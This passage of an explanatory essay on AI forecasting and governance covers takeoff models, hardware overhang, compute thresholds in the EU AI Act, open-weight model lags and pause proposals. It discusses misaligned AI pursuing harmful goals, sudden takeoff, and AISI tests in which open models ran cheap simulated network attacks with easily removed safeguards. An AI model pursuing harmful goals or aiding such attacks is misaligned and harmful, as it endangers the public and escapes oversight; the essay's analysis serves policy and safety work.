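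Thomas Kwa wrote that note to see whether a simpler model would give similar results. He reduced the project's 33 parameters to 8 and left out time horizons and research taste. He also assumed that growth in both compute and human staff slows. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, with growth falling to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Human staff doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year. In the median simulation, AI still automates 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032.

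The date in Kwa's model depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate additional work. If improvements get harder to find at a rate near the top of his range (β = 0.9), the date moves to about 2034. It moves past 2036 only if automation is also slow. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or both factors slow substantially. In the second case, growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn spending into better AI.

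Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses and says he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours. He can't test it well against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. His model is better evidence that the project's dates don't depend on its complexity than that the dates are right.

Faster growth in both factors would bring the dangerous capability sooner. In the simple example, doubling both growth rates shortens the time to reach it from 2.8 years to 1.4. Faster growth might also make the takeoff more sudden. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, 35 percent of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027 have a feedback loop at least roughly as strong as the earlier model's, compared with 17 percent of all simulations.

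Kokotajlo doubts that a slower path would also be a gentler one. If the key breakthroughs come late, companies may have accumulated enormous amounts of compute by then, and the first systems to use those breakthroughs may be very inefficient. Progress could then be extremely fast as AI made better use of the available chips. This situation, called a hardware overhang, is most likely if algorithmic progress slows while companies keep buying chips. If both slowed, fewer chips would be available when a breakthrough came.

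### Which conclusions survive a slowdown

Slower progress affects access to existing capabilities differently from the arrival of new ones. At present rates, better algorithms and cheaper chips would together cut the cost of training a model with an existing capability by a factor of about 90 over three years. If chip prices stopped falling, the factor would be 27. If chip prices kept falling but algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 11. Slowing algorithmic progress is therefore the more effective way to slow the spread of existing capabilities.

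The argument from misalignment changes least, because neither factor determines the goals AI systems have. The argument from gradual disempowerment also changes little, provided that AI eventually becomes good and cheap enough to replace people.

The table below is the author's analysis. "Slowed" means that growth continues at a much lower rate, not that it stops.

| Argument for catastrophe | Compute slowed | Algorithms slowed | Both slowed |
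|---|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival:** dangerous AI comes before people are ready | **Delayed**, and by longer if researchers need more compute to find better algorithms | **Delayed**, because developers need larger training runs to reach the same capability | **Fails** for dates within a few years if the slowdown is large; the danger could still come later |
| **Sudden takeoff:** capability jumps or accelerates too fast for people to respond | **Weakens**, because automated researchers can run fewer experiments; it holds if labour can replace them and r is high | **Weakens** for a software explosion, but **holds** for a single breakthrough, which would have more chips to exploit | **Weakens**, because the feedback loop is slower and fewer chips accumulate; a breakthrough on existing chips remains possible |
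| **Wide access:** many actors obtain dangerous AI | **Holds** for existing capabilities, because better algorithms keep making them cheaper; new ones arrive later | **Weakens**, because costs fall mainly through cheaper chips; theft of model weights remains possible | **Weakens** further, because costs fall slowly and new capabilities arrive later; theft remains possible |
| **Misalignment at any speed:** capable AI pursues harmful goals | **Delayed**, but otherwise **holds**, because less compute does not give AI better goals | **Delayed**, but otherwise **holds**, unless researchers use the time to find safer training methods | **Delayed** longest, but still **holds** if AI eventually becomes capable enough and nobody has solved the problem |

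## Whether limits on compute would hold as algorithms improve

Better algorithms make existing AI capabilities cheaper even when nobody adds chips, so a limit on compute that keeps a dangerous capability out of most people's reach today may not do so for long. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train. Only a few companies and governments could pay for it, and regulators could watch the companies. If the price fell to $1 million, thousands of organisations could pay, and a single malicious or careless one might cause a catastrophe. At present rates of improvement in algorithms and chip prices, that fall would take a little over four and a half years.

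### Cheaper capabilities and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out who gains when a given sum of money buys more capable AI. Their model has two steps:

performance = a(h(money spent on training))

Here h is the number of operations the money buys, which rises as chips get cheaper, and a is the performance a developer gets from those operations, which rises as algorithms improve. Together, these changes cut the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

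Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a fixed level of performance the access effect, and the rising performance that a fixed budget buys the performance effect. They imagine a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". The large company can do so after one round of improvements, the smaller company after two and the individual after three. By then, the large company has reached capabilities that the other two still lack.

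The biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than everyone else, and they increasingly keep their best methods secret. Their lead could therefore grow even as older capabilities spread. The lead would shrink if performance reached a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gives almost no advantage at that task.

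If this model is right, most dangerous capabilities will appear first at a few rich companies. Governments would know whom to watch, and society would have some time to prepare before others caught up. These companies could use that time to build defences with their better models, for instance by fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The companies would also have more inference compute, so they could run more copies of their models.

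A better model is not always a good defence against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. Governments may then have to restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders. The leaders' advantage also helps little if they can't control their most advanced models. A careful company might recognise that it can't control a model and shelve it, but cheaper training would eventually let somebody less careful build a similar one.

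A few dangerous tools may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Similar specialised tools could help people design biological weapons, and a limit aimed at large general-purpose models would not cover them.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that a government monitors or forbids training runs above some lower number. A developer can get under the limit once algorithmic efficiency has risen enough:

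years = log (compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log (yearly efficiency gain)

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP | Years until it needs less than 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |

All three rates are within the range of published estimates, so nobody can say whether a limit of 10²⁵ operations would hold for one year or nearly six. Cheaper chips do not affect these numbers, because the limit is set in operations, but they do let more people afford a training run just below the limit.

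A developer trying to get under the limit would usually be copying a capability that someone else has already demonstrated. Scher's median estimate is that the compute needed to catch up in this way falls 16-fold a year, which would bring it below 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months. But a developer who has to stay below a limit can't make full use of methods that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for small runs of constant size imply that efficiency doubles only every 13 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take about 3.6 years, and perhaps longer without another advance as large as the Transformer.

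### Thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The Act does not forbid training such a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters if efficient models become dangerous.

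Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" (ai-act-law.eu). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Where the threshold is set now has financial consequences, because the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

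France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to spare their companies some of the regulation, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Raising the threshold makes sense if regulators want to cover only frontier models. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would have had to rise to roughly 10²⁷ by 2026 to keep pace. But if regulators want to cover every model at least as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023, they should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the 2026 threshold would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 3,000 times lower than the one that tracks the frontier.

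Neither would work well by itself, as some of Epoch AI's figures illustrate:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |

GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, while the two DeepSeek models are below it and score higher. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10²³ would cover both DeepSeek models, but it would also cover Llama 2-70B, which is much weaker than the others. The compute figures are estimates, and an error of about a factor of three could put DeepSeek-R1 above the EU's threshold.

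An official or adviser quoted by Pinsent Masons recommends supplementing the threshold with benchmarks of what models can do. Benchmarks would help with efficient models and with models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer, which adds nothing to their training compute. Still, a regulator can estimate compute before a training run starts, but can't test a model until it exists.

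### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, offer the best current evidence on how fast capabilities spread. From January to late May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That estimate treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by more than statistical uncertainty could explain. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has grown slightly.

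The true gap may be larger. Companies keep some of their best closed models unreleased, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also depends on the task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

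Cyberattacks are more directly relevant to misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from the hacking tasks. The seven-month figure, from the simulated networks, is less reliable because AISI used only a few of them and they had no active defenders.

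The attacks were also cheap. A long attempt on the corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress than the other two, but somebody with $10,000 could run it more than 8,000 times. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the attacks. Users can often remove such safeguards, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released.

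AISI does not assume that the lag will stay this short, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026. British and American government testers later found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders may therefore have more than four to seven months to prepare for the newest abilities, though the best open models are still getting more dangerous.

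These lags are much shorter than the 2.1 years in the worked example. Most people who get a powerful model will use weights released by a well-funded developer rather than train the model themselves. Over the next few years, decisions about what to release may affect access more than the falling cost of training does.

Efficiency still helps explain how the open developers keep up. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Josephson compares this with 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour for either chip, the runs would have cost about $5.6 million and $62 million.

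That is an elevenfold difference, but the figures cover only final training runs, so developing DeepSeek-V3 cost more than $5.6 million. At the two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's study, final runs took 12 to 23 percent of research and development compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its total spending on that compute was four to eight times the cost of the final run. The H100 is also the more powerful chip, so the hours are not directly comparable.

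The comparison also does not give a yearly rate of progress, because the two models are nearly the same age. They differ mainly in design, since DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3.1 405B is not. GPT-4 is a better starting point for measuring change over time. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, used about a sixth of the compute and scored 7 points higher, which implies that efficiency grew at least 2.9-fold a year. Two models from different companies are weak evidence, but this rate is close to the usual threefold estimate.

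### What each proposal would restrict

Regulators use a threshold like the EU's to decide which developers to examine. It doesn't directly restrict compute or algorithms. Export controls on chips do restrict compute, which affects experiments and finished models as well as training runs. Josephson expects these controls to slow the discovery of methods that are useful only at scale, including the kind that made DeepSeek-V3 efficient, but not to stop progress, because some useful methods also work in small models. Consistent with this view, DeepSeek trained a very good model with limited access to the best chips, though nobody knows how much better it would have been without the controls.

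Pilz and colleagues see another use for control over large computing clusters, because running millions of copies of a model takes a lot of chips even after training becomes cheap. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down models that were causing harm. This would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one copy.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed a treaty that covers chips and algorithms. According to Forethought, the treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, low enough to rule out new models as large as DeepSeek-V3. The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years, so they would also ban research into better algorithms. They admit that such a ban is "controversial and normally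 a bad idea", but consider it necessary to prevent superintelligence.

The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the cap. Inspectors can look for the building full of chips and the large supply of electricity that a huge training run needs, but small experiments can run on a few machines and good ideas can spread in conversation. Forethought argues that the ban may also be less necessary than the drafters believe. If most past gains depended on growing compute, the threefold rate is too high once training runs stop growing, and the cap would hold for longer without a ban.

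*AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would do nearly the opposite, with training runs growing from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while governments tried to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method gets easier to notice as training runs grow. Researchers could probably avoid publishing such methods, but preventing their discovery would be difficult.

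The 2026 calls to "pace" AI development concern the speed of progress, whatever its source. The employees who signed July's letter wanted governments to be able to slow automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU had already put much of this into law. Unlike a compute threshold, an agreement on pace could cover algorithms, compute and AI's role in research together. But outsiders would have to verify what companies do with their chips and staff, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest that this is hard even for invited evaluators.

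If the leading companies stopped under an agreement but open-weight developers continued at their present rate, the open-weight developers would catch up in roughly four to seven months on the measures above. They might take longer, because some of them probably learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Pilz and colleagues think a voluntary pause is likely to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they are not confident that even this would be enough.

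### Whether a pause would store up progress

A common objection to limiting compute is that it would create a hardware overhang. Suppose governments cap training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for three years but chip factories keep producing. If the world's AI computing capacity continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, it will be 36 times as large when the cap ends. Developers could then train models with 36 times as much compute within months. Without the cap, the same increase would have taken three years, and people could have studied the intermediate models.

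The cap would still have delayed those larger models by three years. Whether the delay is worth the jump depends on how people use the time. The delay would help researchers a lot if they can learn to make AI safe by studying today's models. It would help much less if they need to see slightly stronger models first, as Davidson's worries about a fast takeoff suggest, and they would then still face the jump.

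The objection applies mainly to limits on training runs. If a broad treaty also limited chip production, far fewer chips would be available when the cap ended.

Better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise 27-fold over three years. But if progress depends on scale, it slows when training runs stop growing. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, as in small runs of constant size, the gain would be about 6.8-fold. This is a good reason to expect less progress during the pause, but growth might still not resume smoothly afterwards, because a method that saves little compute under the cap may save far more in a larger run. Developers would discover this only when the cap ended.

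A cap on training runs would also leave most compute unrestricted. Final training runs probably use about 5% of OpenAI's compute, and the company could use the rest for smaller experiments or automated researchers. If those researchers can make progress without frontier-scale experiments, a software explosion could begin even if every training run stayed under the cap.

Governments could make the end of a pause less abrupt by raising the cap in stages. If they tripled it immediately and then every six months, developers would have to wait 18 months for the full 36-fold increase. Until then, governments would have to enforce the cap against companies that already owned enough chips to exceed it.
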